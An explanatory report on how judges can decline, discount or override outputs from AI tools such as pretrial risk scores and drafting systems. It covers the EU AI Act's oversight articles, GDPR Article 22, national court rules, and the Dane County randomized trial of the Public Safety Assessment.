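# How judges can refuse AI outputs and keep the final decision in court

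## What it means for a judge to refuse an AI output

Courts in many countries use software to score defendants, check filings, search for earlier cases and draft rulings. An AI output is anything such a tool produces for the judge. A judge refuses an output by deciding the case without it, giving it little or no weight, or deciding against what it recommends. Court systems that adopt these tools commonly promise that a human will still decide. For example, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026, commits the judges of England and Wales to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Judges can keep that promise only if they are able to refuse outputs, since a judge who had to accept every output would not be deciding the case.

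"Artificial intelligence" is a loose term in this setting. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for US judges, uses it for computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. This definition covers chatbots and much older statistical scoring methods, both of which courts use.

### What reaches the judge

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, distinguishes predictive tools from generative ones. Predictive tools find patterns in past cases and use them to classify or forecast, while generative tools write new text.

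The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a predictive tool that US courts use after an arrest, when a judge must decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a project that helps courts use the tool, lists its nine factors in *How the PSA Works*: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six facts about past convictions, missed court dates and incarceration. Software adds up weighted points and produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a flag, present or absent, for a new violent arrest.

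Those results are predicted likelihoods and don't include a recommendation. The recommendation comes from a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, so two counties can score the same defendant identically and recommend different conditions.

The PSA is also simple enough for a judge to follow the arithmetic. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal risk tools, reports that most tools in use rely on classical statistics and that machine learning is rare. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of an event, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

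Other tools check paperwork. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested one in Los Angeles in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). When a debt buyer requests a judgment against an absent defendant, the assistant compares the request with the requirements of California law and flags any that the file does not support.

China's courts have had the Same Type Case Reference system since 2015. According to Ferrari and her co-authors, a judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record, and the software retrieves comparable judgments from a national database. It can also suggest an outcome, calculate an expected sentence and draft a judgment.

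Large language models, the generative systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do most of the drafting. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the country's highest court for non-constitutional matters, uses one named Logos to prepare case reports and draft decisions, and in November 2026 the court was preparing to train its justices on it (Bonin, 2026, *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*). A manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges allows AI in practically every stage of preparing a decision, from the first reading of the file to the revision of the ruling (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*). Unlike points tables, language models sometimes "hallucinate", generating plausible but false text, including false citations to cases.

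### How common use is

The most careful figures on individual judges come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues drew a random sample of 502 from the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals court judges. They emailed each a short questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 replied. Daniel Linna, who co-led the work, says in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that, to the team's knowledge, it is the first such study to use a random sample of federal judges.

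Of the judges who replied, 61.6 percent had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily, and 38.4 percent had never used any. But when asked later what they used AI for, 51 percent chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. The researchers attribute the inconsistency to oversight, infrequent use, or both. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and it does not account for the possibility that judges with strong views on AI were more likely to answer. It seems safe to say that around half of federal judges had at least tried these tools and that a minority used them regularly.

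Most of this use does not involve making decisions. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0 percent, followed by document review at 15.5 percent. Five of the 110 judges who answered the question used AI to inform decisions, and two used it to make them. The typical output in a federal judge's chambers is therefore an answer to a legal question. The survey has little bearing on risk scores, because the twelve tools it covered were chatbots and legal research products and because it left out state courts, where most American judges sit.

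Judges may also receive AI outputs without knowing it, and they can hardly refuse those. Nearly 40 percent reported that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, but some admitted that they did not know what their staff did. One judge described a law clerk who, after writing a memo, asked an AI tool for its own version out of curiosity. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. That experiment did no harm, but PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that two judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors.

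Brazil's judiciary has gone further in adopting AI than that of the United States. AI is present in 94 percent of Brazil's judiciary, according to *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026). But only 5.5 percent of Brazilian judges systematically disclose when they use it, according to National Council of Justice figures cited in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026).

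### Four acts of refusal in one bail case

Suppose police arrest a man for burglary and a judge must decide whether to release him. His PSA scores are 1 for missing court and 2 for a new arrest. Fresno County, California, uses the same scores to illustrate the tool, and there they lead to release on recognizance, which means the defendant goes free on a promise to return. The county gives success rates of 89 percent for the first score and 85 percent for the second. The judge therefore receives a recommendation to release the man.

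The judge could decline to use the tool, leave the assessment unopened, and decide from the charge, the criminal record and the lawyers' arguments.

The judge may instead read the assessment and then learn from defence counsel that it draws on the record of another man with the same name. Because the scores contain no information about this defendant, the judge disregards them, giving them no weight despite having seen them.

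Now suppose the record is the right one, but the prosecutor shows that the man repeatedly missed hearings as a teenager. The PSA leaves this out because it counts only adult criminal history, according to Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018). The low score is still evidence, since it reflects how people with similar adult records have behaved, but it deserves less trust than usual, and a judge who trusts it less for this reason is discounting it.

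Finally, the judge may order supervision or jail although the recommendation was release. That is an override.

An override concerns the result, while the other acts concern how much weight the output gets in reaching it. A judge can do either without the other. One judge may disregard the scores entirely and still release the man, as recommended, for independent reasons. Another may accept both scores as accurate but override the recommendation because the man has threatened a witness, a danger neither score measures. Researchers who compare recommendations with orders in court records can see only the overrides, so a high rate of agreement could mean that judges accepted the outputs blindly or that they examined every case closely and happened to agree. If the output is a prediction with no recommendation, the judge has nothing to override and can only decide how much to believe it.

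The same terms apply to other outputs. A judge can decline to use a drafting tool by writing the ruling unaided, discount a suggested precedent because its facts are only loosely similar, or override a filing check by granting a judgment that the software recommended rejecting.

### Why refusal is meant as a safeguard

Even a good tool is wrong about many individuals. On Fresno County's figures, about 11 in every 100 people with the best possible score for attendance will miss a court date. This does not make the score defective, since it means only that about 89 in 100 will attend. But the judge has to decide about one defendant, and the score cannot show whether he will be among the 89 or the 11.

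Researchers usually measure how well a tool ranks people by risk using the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that the tool gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who went on to fail than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six US pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found values between 0.64 and 0.73. This means the tools rank the wrong person as the greater risk in roughly three pairs out of ten. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can make a tool look much better than it is. If fewer than 5 percent of defendants reoffend, software that predicts "no new offence" for everybody is useless even though it is right more than 95 percent of the time.

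In pretrial work, a false positive is a person the tool rates as high risk who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. A false negative is a person with a low rating who then fails to appear or commits a new offence. The court's threshold for "high risk" affects how many of each it gets. If a 20 percent chance of reoffending is enough, more harmless people will be labelled high risk than with a threshold of 45 percent, but the higher threshold will miss more dangerous people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that choosthe threshold is a value judgement that data cannot settle. False negatives are also easier to see than false positives, because a new arrest exposes them, whereas a person jailed until trial has no chance to prove that he would have come back.

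A second reason for refusal is that a tool works only from the facts in its data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded characteristics such as age, charges and criminal history. They write the judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). Here *U* stands for facts about the case that the data do not capture, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. *ε* stands for noise, which includes the defendant's demeanour, the judge's fatigue, and other cues that carry little or no information. *U* is the judge's private information and the best argument for letting judges refuse, but *ε* also affects the judge's prediction. A refusal improves the prediction only when the benefit of *U* outweighs the distortion from *ε*, and the two can feel alike to the judge.

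A judge may also accept every number behind a recommendation and still depart from it, because the tool's estimate does not settle the question before the court. The PSA estimates the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest. The judge must decide whether the state may hold a person who has not yet had a trial, and the legal starting point is that "liberty is the norm", as APPR notes, quoting the US Supreme Court. A probability does not determine how much risk justifies detention. The gap is wider at sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence and retribution, which a forecast of reoffending does not measure.

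### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output when the judge would have decided correctly without it. In the bail case, the judge would be over-relying if he released the man because of his scores but, without them, would have noticed the signs that the man was about to leave the state. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output and deciding wrongly, for instance by jailing a man with an accurate low score because he seemed sullen in court.

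One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Worledge and colleagues consider it most damaging when people would have done the task correctly on their own. Most rules about judges and AI address this danger, but a court is not necessarily safer the more its judges refuse AI outputs.

Whether a judge's refusal of an AI output counts as under-reliance depends on what the right answer was, and in law that is often disputed. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model decided cases under nearly the same conditions as a group of human judges and followed the law more accurately than they did. In cases like these, a judge who routinely rejected such a model's reading of precedent would often be rejecting the correct one. But the model's strict adherence to the rules resembled that of a group of students,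 whom few people would want on the bench, and the paper leaves open whether the model was the better or the worse judge. Some of the human judges' departures from precedent may have been mistakes, and others may have been judgement.

### Formal and effective authority

A judge has formal authority to refuse an AI output when the law permits it. Judges clearly have this authority with the PSA. California's courts tell the public in a leaflet, *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, that a judge always makes the final decision, and APPR also says that the tool does not replace judicial discretion.

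Effective authority is the practical ability to use that power. Besides permission, the judge first needs information. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to show the result for each of the nine factors in every report and to keep the three scores separate. A judge who can see the factor results can spot a conviction that belongs to somebody else, which a single combined number would hide.

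Time matters as much as the right to reject a draft, because people with heavy workloads may not have time to write another. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court have on average about four minutes to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in each default case. Ferrari and colleagues found that Brazilian judges issue about 8.6 final rulings per working day, in addition to procedural orders.

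Judges also vary in their skill with AI. In the Northwestern survey, 45.5 percent of the federal judges said that their court administration had provided no AI training, and 15.7 percent were unsure whether it had.

Finally, a judge must be able to refuse an output without being penalized. China's similar-case system comes with accountability rules that require judges to decide consistently with earlier judgments, and Ferrari and her co-authors write that it was partly meant to tighten supervision of ordinary judges and restrict their discretion. A judge there may think the suggested outcome is wrong for the case and still have good reason to follow it.

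## The legal rules that give judges the power to refuse

Judges had the power to refuse advice long before courts used software. Constitutions and procedural codes give judicial power to judges, guarantee the parties an independent tribunal, and leave judges free to reject what an expert tells them. Recent AI laws mostly restate these principles, though some also impose duties on the companies that build AI tools for courts and on the courts that use them.

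### Delegation, independence and expert evidence

A judge may take help with a case but may not let somebody else decide it. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957). A federal judge had referred two long antitrust cases to a special master, an outside lawyer who hears evidence and reports to the court. The Supreme Court upheld an order cancelling the referrals. It held that the judge's crowded docket did not justify them and that handing over the basic issues came close to abdicating the judicial function. Judges could still use masters for narrower tasks, just as they now let law clerks draft opinions.

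Software can take over a decision that no one formally referred to it. In 2008, the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automated systems can amount in practice to a delegation of rulemaking power. Carnat's *Automation as Delegation of Power* extends this concern to judges who use language models. It cites a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who reached a decision, had a language model generate reasoning for it, and then revised that reasoning. Those judges chose the outcome themselves, but judges sometimes discover that a decision cannot be justified when they have to write out the reasons, and they may miss this if a model supplies the reasons for them.

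The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), advise against delegating legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI. A ban on delegating only the final decision would still allow judges to delegate both. CEPEJ is not part of the European Union.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives parties the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. In *Parlov-Tkalčić v. Croatia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that judges must be free from undue influence inside the judiciary, for instance from a court president, as well as from the government. CEPEJ applies the same principle to software and considers independence at risk when judges feel direct or indirect pressure to follow AI recommendations. The right belongs to the parties,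 so a judge who is content to follow the software cannot waive it for them.

The closest precedent for an AI output is probably an expert's report. Under France's Code of Civil Procedure, an expert's findings do not bind the judge, and the expert may not give opinions on the law. A Scottish court explained the reason for such rules in *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh* (1953), a dispute about whether blasting for a sewer had damaged a house. It held that experts must give the judge the criteria for testing their conclusions, so that the judge can form an independent view. On that reasoning, a judge has good grounds to reject an AI score that comes with no explanation of its basis.

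A judge's freedom to reject expert evidence has limits. In *TUI v Griffiths* (2023), a holidaymaker sued a tour company over a stomach illness, relying on an expert report that blamed the hotel's food. The company never cross-examined the expert, but the trial judge rejected the report anyway. The UK Supreme Court held that the trial was unfair because the expert had no chance to answer the criticisms. A judge might face a similar complaint for rejecting an AI analysis that one side had put in evidence if nobody had raised the grounds for rejection at the hearing.

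The comparison with experts works less well for tools that judges use in private. Lawyers can question an expert in open court, and the expert owes duties to that court. A chatbot used in chambers is more like an adviser whom the parties never meet. American courts have at least treated risk scores roughly as they treat expert opinion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider a score but not to treat it as decisive.

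In August 2025 the US federal judiciary's rules committee published a draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment. Under the draft, if a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the evidence would have to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The proposal has since stalled. Even if adopted, it would cover only evidence that the parties offer, not a risk score or draft ruling that the court obtained for itself.

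### Court tools that count as high-risk in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is much more detailed. Carnat observes that it follows the logic of product safety law. The Act divides most duties between "providers", who develop a system and put it on the market, and "deployers", who use it in their work. The deployer in a courthouse will usually be the court itself or the ministry that runs it. The rules on human oversight apply to systems the Act classifies as "high-risk".

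Point 8 of Annex III to the EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular case. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, explains that this classification is meant to address the risk of bias, error and opacity in tools that could affect individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial.

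A provider must classify the tool before selling it. If the tool's intended purpose falls within point 8, it is high-risk unless the provider can show that an exemption in Article 6(3) applies. The exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improving work a human has already completed, and detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions. A tool that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, cannot qualify for any exemption.

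The EU's executive has published worked examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. The table gives a selection.

| What the tool does | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the facts and submissions | High-risk | It interprets the facts and applies the law |
| Analyses the facts of a case to select precedents and suggest how they apply | High-risk | It assists with the core judicial task |
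| Recommends whether a claim is admissible, beyond technical checks | High-risk | It makes a substantive assessment close to the decision |
| Sorts incoming claims by type of case | Exempt | The task is procedural or preparatory |
| Searches published case law and summarises the results | Exempt | The task is narrow and procedural |
| Improves the style of a judgment the judge has written | Exempt | A human has already done the work |
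| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8 | It does no legal or factual analysis |
| Builds a timeline of events from the evidence | Outside point 8 | It organises material without drawing conclusions |

A judgment-drafting system such as Brazil's Logos would be classed as high-risk if a European court used it. The Los Angeles AI assistant for default judgments probably would be too, because its flags are closer to recommendations on admissibility than to clerical work such as sorting mail.

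In its timeline example, the Commission treats such tools as organising the evidence rather than evaluating it, so the Act's oversight rules would not cover them. This seems too generous, because a timeline that leaves out one telephone call can mislead a judge as badly as a poor summary of the law, and the omission is harder to notice.

Bail scores are harder to classify. The Act defines AI partly by whether a system infers how to generate its outputs, so a fixed points table like the PSA may not qualify. A more complex score might fall under point 8 or the separate entries for law enforcement. It could not use the exemptions, because it profiles the defendant. The Act also bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime.

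Providers cannot avoid the high-risk rules by promising that a judge will make the decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change a tool's purpose. It can only help a provider show that the tool's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. The draft also treats several linked modules as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision. For example, a company could not avoid the rules by selling a fact-extractor, a case-finder and a text generator separately if together they draft rulings.

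The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) may still change, and they will not be binding even when final. The Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, covers refusal. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text. Under paragraph 4, a high-risk system must reach the deployer in a form that lets its human overseers decide not to use it in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

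Most of the powers in Article 14 match the acts of refusal in the bail case. A judge can decline to use the system, or can disregard or override its output in the ordinary sense of those words. Reversing an output means undoing one that has already taken effect, such as a notice the software sent automatically. Article 14 does not mention discounting, but overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and understand the system's capacities and limitations. A judge needs both abilities to give an output partial weight.

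Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly regulates products. It requires the provider to build and supply a system that people can overrule. A judge probably could not use it against a court president who insisted on following the tool, and would have to rely instead on the constitution or the right to an independent tribunal. But if a drafting system gave judges no way to discard its draft, the provider would be in breach of Article 14, even in a country that already guarantees judicial independence.

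The wording also leaves room for argument. Providers need to enable oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they can either build a safeguard into the software or identify one for the deployer to put in place. A provider might therefore design a screen that displays the source of every statement, or it might instruct courts to check a sample of outputs each month, which works only if the courts do it.

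Article 26 requires the court, as deployer, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Judges already have authority under the constitution, so the authority requirement matters more for the clerks and research attorneys who may see an output first. A clerk who spots an error cannot oversee the software effectively without permission to depart from its result.

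"Support" could prove the most important word in Article 26 for judges. The Act does not define it, and a judge could reasonably argue that it includes enough time to check an output, since even the best training is of little use to someone with four minutes per file. Nobody can yet make that argument in court under Article 26, because it does not yet apply to court tools.

### When the EU duties begin

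The oversight rules for court tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would check compliance. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date for all high-risk systems listed in Annex III. As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 imposes a duty on anyone who supplies or uses a court tool.

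The high-risk rules will generally cover a system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If a court installed a judgment-drafting system in November 2027 and the supplier made only minor updates, the court could use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties applied. During that time, the judge would have to rely on national law and the European Convention for protection.

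### General chatbots that judges use informally

Even after 2027, the Act's oversight rules may not cover the tools that many judges use. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the provider's intended purpose determines whether a system is high-risk, so a chatbot sold for general use and not presented as a tool for courts is not high-risk. If a judge asks that chatbot how to interpret a contract, Article 14 does not apply, even though the judge is using it for the kind of work that point 8 describes.

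When CEPEJ surveyed its network of member states in October 2025, 33 of the 43 countries responded, and 46 percent of those confirmed that their courts used generative AI. Of these, 74 percent mentioned standard products such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and 52 percent mentioned customised ones (they could choose both). Most used generative AI for summarising and editing, and none reported using it to estimate legal outcomes.

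Some judges have used ChatGPT on their own initiative. Carnat lists documented cases from Colombia, Mexico, Peru and India, where judges consulted it about therapy coverage for autism, bail law, virtual hearings and how to calculate child support. These judges had no established regulatory framework or specialised legal tool. A Dutch judge has also used ChatGPT to help reach a verdict.

Article 25 of the Act could narrow the gap. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A court that configured a chatbot for legal research and gave it to all its judges might well fall under this rule. It is much less clear that one judge typing a question into a public website has changed the product's purpose. It would be absurd to treat that judge as a provider who must prepare technical documentation and assess the system's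 conformity.

Courts can deal with the problem more directly by controlling which tools judges use. CEPEJ recommends customised systems under public control, and England and Wales allows only approved tools for judicial purposes. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), also reminds judges there not to enter private information into public AI tools.

A judge who consults a chatbot privately is freer to ignore its answer than a judge with an official system, because nobody who might object sees the answer. But the judge lacks the other things Article 14 is meant to provide, such as reliable information about the tool's limits and some warning against trusting it too readily.

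### Who must counter automation bias

Article 14 is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of this bias, especially when the systems provide information or recommendations for human decisions. But a judge who is aware of the bias can still be subject to it.

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act places too much responsibility on providers and relies too heavily on making people aware of automation bias. They say the bias also arises from a system's design and the setting in which people use it, and that the law should hold both providers and deployers accountable.

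A reasonable argument for starting with the provider is that only the provider can decide whether a drafting tool shows its sources, expresses uncertainty, or presents one confident answer instead of two competing ones. A court that buys the finished product can do little about these choices. But the provider does not know whether a judge will read the output early in the morning or after forty other cases. It also has no say over how many cases the judge must decide, and a warning on the screen will not make up for an impossible workload.

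Either approach would be difficult to enforce. To show that a provider or a court had failed to prevent automation bias in a particular case, a litigant would need evidence that the judge followed the output because of the bias and not because it seemed right. The ruling would rarely contain such evidence.

In its guidelines, CEPEJ advises designers not to make generative models as persuasive as possible and asks courts to provide continuous training. It says judges should rigorously evaluate every result and take a critical, "even dissenting", attitude to some of the software's proposals. It also wants judges to learn about the "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by a system's apparent accuracy stops consulting the original case-law databases and documents.

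EU law has meanwhile become less demanding about training. Article 4 of the AI Act applies to AI systems generally, so it can cover a court's use of ordinary chatbots. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Amendments in July 2026 replaced this with a duty to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, in order to reduce the burden, particularly on smaller organisations. A court that offered its judges an online course might now comply even if few of them learned much from it.

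### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

The Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) suggests that the article may be relevant to a judge who receives a score, even though a human makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender had refused the loan. The applicant then asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained its methods only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

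The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the referring German court, a bank refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court was concerned that people would otherwise be unable to get an explanation from either organisation. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

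If the same reasoning applied in court, a judge's signature would not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. If judges almost always followed a tool's score, the tool could legally count as making the decision, even if the judges were allowed to refuse its output.

Frequent agreement with a tool would not show that judges rely on it, since they can reach the same conclusions on their own. The Court did not say how strongly someone must draw on a score before the score counts as the decision, and its ruling concerned credit rather than adjudication.

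The GDPR, including Article 22, does not cover the work of criminal courts, which falls under a separate EU directive on law enforcement data. Article 11 of that directive similarly restricts solely automated decisions but allows national law to authorise them if the person affected can at least obtain human intervention. Neither law allows data protection authorities to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a defendant who thought that a judge had merely adopted a score would probably have to raise the point on appeal.

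### National and international texts compared

Official texts on AI in courts differ in how much they add to the promise that a human decides. The texts that give judges the clearest right to refuse AI outputs don't always have the most legal force.

Virginia's 2025 statute on AI in criminal justice adds very little. It prohibits making certain decisions, including those about pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing and parole, without "the involvement of a human decision-maker". It also preserves any objection to an AI recommendation that the law already allows. The statute is binding, but "involvement" is a low standard, since a judge who glanced at a recommendation and signed the order would arguably meet it.

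Italy's Law 132/2025 is more exact, reserving to the judge in Article 15 every decision on the interpretation and application of the law, the evaluation of facts and evidence, and the adoption of rulings. An Italian judge who let software weigh the witnesses' evidence would therefore break the rule, even if the judge chose the final outcome. A right to refuse an output follows from this reservation, though the law does not state it separately. The law also provides for training and, until the AI Act is fully in effect, requires the Ministry of Justice's authorisation for the use of AI in the ordinary courts.

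In opinions issued in December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court stated that AI may not replace judges in making decisions, however far the technology advances, and that its results serve only as a reference. The opinions also give users an explicit right to choose whether to accept help from judicial AI and to stop using it at any time. On paper, this gives Chinese judges a clearer right to decline a tool than judges have in Virginia or Italy.

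But the same opinions encourage courts to use AI to supervise judges, including software that issues a warning when a judgment deviates from those in similar cases. A judge can close the research assistant but may still have to explain the judgment to a supervisor whom another program has alerted.

Under CEPEJ's guidelines, AI outputs are never binding, judges cannot be required to use them, and judges should have a right to opt out of receiving AI suggestions at all. The opt-out could be valuable because a judge who has already seen a recommendation may find it hard to disregard. Judges also do not have to give specific reasons for departing from a recommendation, and CEPEJ wants designers to remove any mechanism that pressures them to give such reasons.

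The guidelines are not entirely consistent. In a passage on training, CEPEJ recommends that judges should not have to activate an AI system themselves and that procedural laws should determine in advance when it is used. This would make courts' practice more uniform, but it is hard to reconcile with a judge's personal right to opt out. One possible reading is that the system would run by default and each judge could switch it off. The guidelines are only advice, and because they cover generative AI, a judge facing a statistical risk score could cite them only by analogy.

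Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees nearly all of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615/2025 in March 2025. The resolution lets judges use language models as support, but they remain fully responsible for their decisions and are not bound by solutions AI proposes. It also makes it easier for judges to depart from AI outputs by requiring systems to let users review the content in detail and see the data and method behind it. Tools that make users entirely dependent on a result they cannot change or review are prohibited.

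The resolution bans tools that assess people's personality, characteristics or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as a basis for judicial decisions. Brazilian judges should therefore not have to decide how much weight to give the kind of risk score that many American judges see every day.

In England and Wales, the position statement of October 2026 describes the judge's authority mainly as a responsibility. According to Scottish Legal News' report *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material used in judicial work. The duty to approve implies a power to withhold approval, and a judge who passively accepts AI-generated material breaches their own obligations.

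Under the statement, a central steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI assesses legal, ethical, operational and security issues before new tools or uses can go ahead, and gives people a way to escalate concerns. The Judicial College provides training, and the judiciary's trials have examined how much human checking the outputs need. A judge who had to discover a tool's weaknesses alone would find it much harder to refuse its results. However, the statement is a policy of the judiciary and does not have the force of a statute.

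UNESCO's 2025 guidelines are broader still because they were written for legal systems around the world. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*, a summary by a civil society project, describes them as a reference point for national and local rules. They call for meaningful human oversight, auditability and a clear allocation of responsibility, with recommendations that range from buying a system to continually evaluating it. A UNESCO survey had found that many people working in justice systems already used AI but few had received formal training. A strong majority of respondents wanted mandatory rules, but the guidelines are not binding.

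## What judges do when a tool recommends a decision

Judges often reject a risk tool's recommendations. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge went against the Public Safety Assessment in about a quarter of the cases where the judge saw its recommendation. In Virginia, judges rejected more than half of a risk score's recommendations to keep nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. It is hard to tell whether they reject the right ones, because an override makes a prediction more accurate only if the tool was wrong, and courts rarely find out whether it was.

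### The Dane County trial

After an arrest in Dane County, a judge must choose between a signature bond (the local name for release on recognizance) and cash bail, which the person must deposit before release. A local formula turns the PSA's scores into a recommendation for one or the other. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 of these decisions from the first randomized controlled trial of the PSA.

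The researchers had a PSA recommendation for every case, and each recommendation had an even chance of being shown to the judge. The judge made the decision either way, so the county could run the trial without letting software decide anything. The researchers could also check how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge hadn't seen. The table combines counts from the preprint of the article (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

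| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw the recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Total agreement | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

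Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points. The 75.5 percent agreement does not by itself show strong deference, because the judge reached the recommended result in seven cases out of ten without seeing any recommendation (left-hand column). Presumably this is because judges consider some of the same facts that the PSA uses, such as past convictions.

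Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. According to the trial's own counts, the correct figure is 75.5 percent. The 70 percent figure is how often judges' decisions matched recommendations they had not seen, so it cannot measure compliance.

Seeing the PSA's recommendations also moved the judge's decisions somewhat toward them. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52 percent after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge's use of cash bail fell from 15 percent to 11 percent. These shifts almost cancelled out, so about a quarter of defendants received cash bail in each half of the trial.

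After seeing the PSA's recommendation, the judge overrode it in 232 cases. The judge was more lenient than the tool in 162 of them and harsher in 70.

The trial may understate the tool's influence. A judge who sees the PSA's recommendations in half of all cases could learn to anticipate them in the other half, which would make decisions in the two halves more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume this did not happen, and they kept only first-arrest cases to make the assumption more believable.

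### What nobody can observe about a defendant

To judge whether a bail decision was correct, researchers need to know what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Court records show this only for defendants who received one, since those given cash bail either stayed in jail or left under a different condition. This is called the selective labels problem, because the decision that researchers want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can observe.

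One shortcut is to assume that people given cash bail would have behaved like released people of the same age and criminal record. But the judge may have set bail because of something the data don't include, such as a threat the defendant made in the courtroom. The two groups would then differ even if their ages and records matched.

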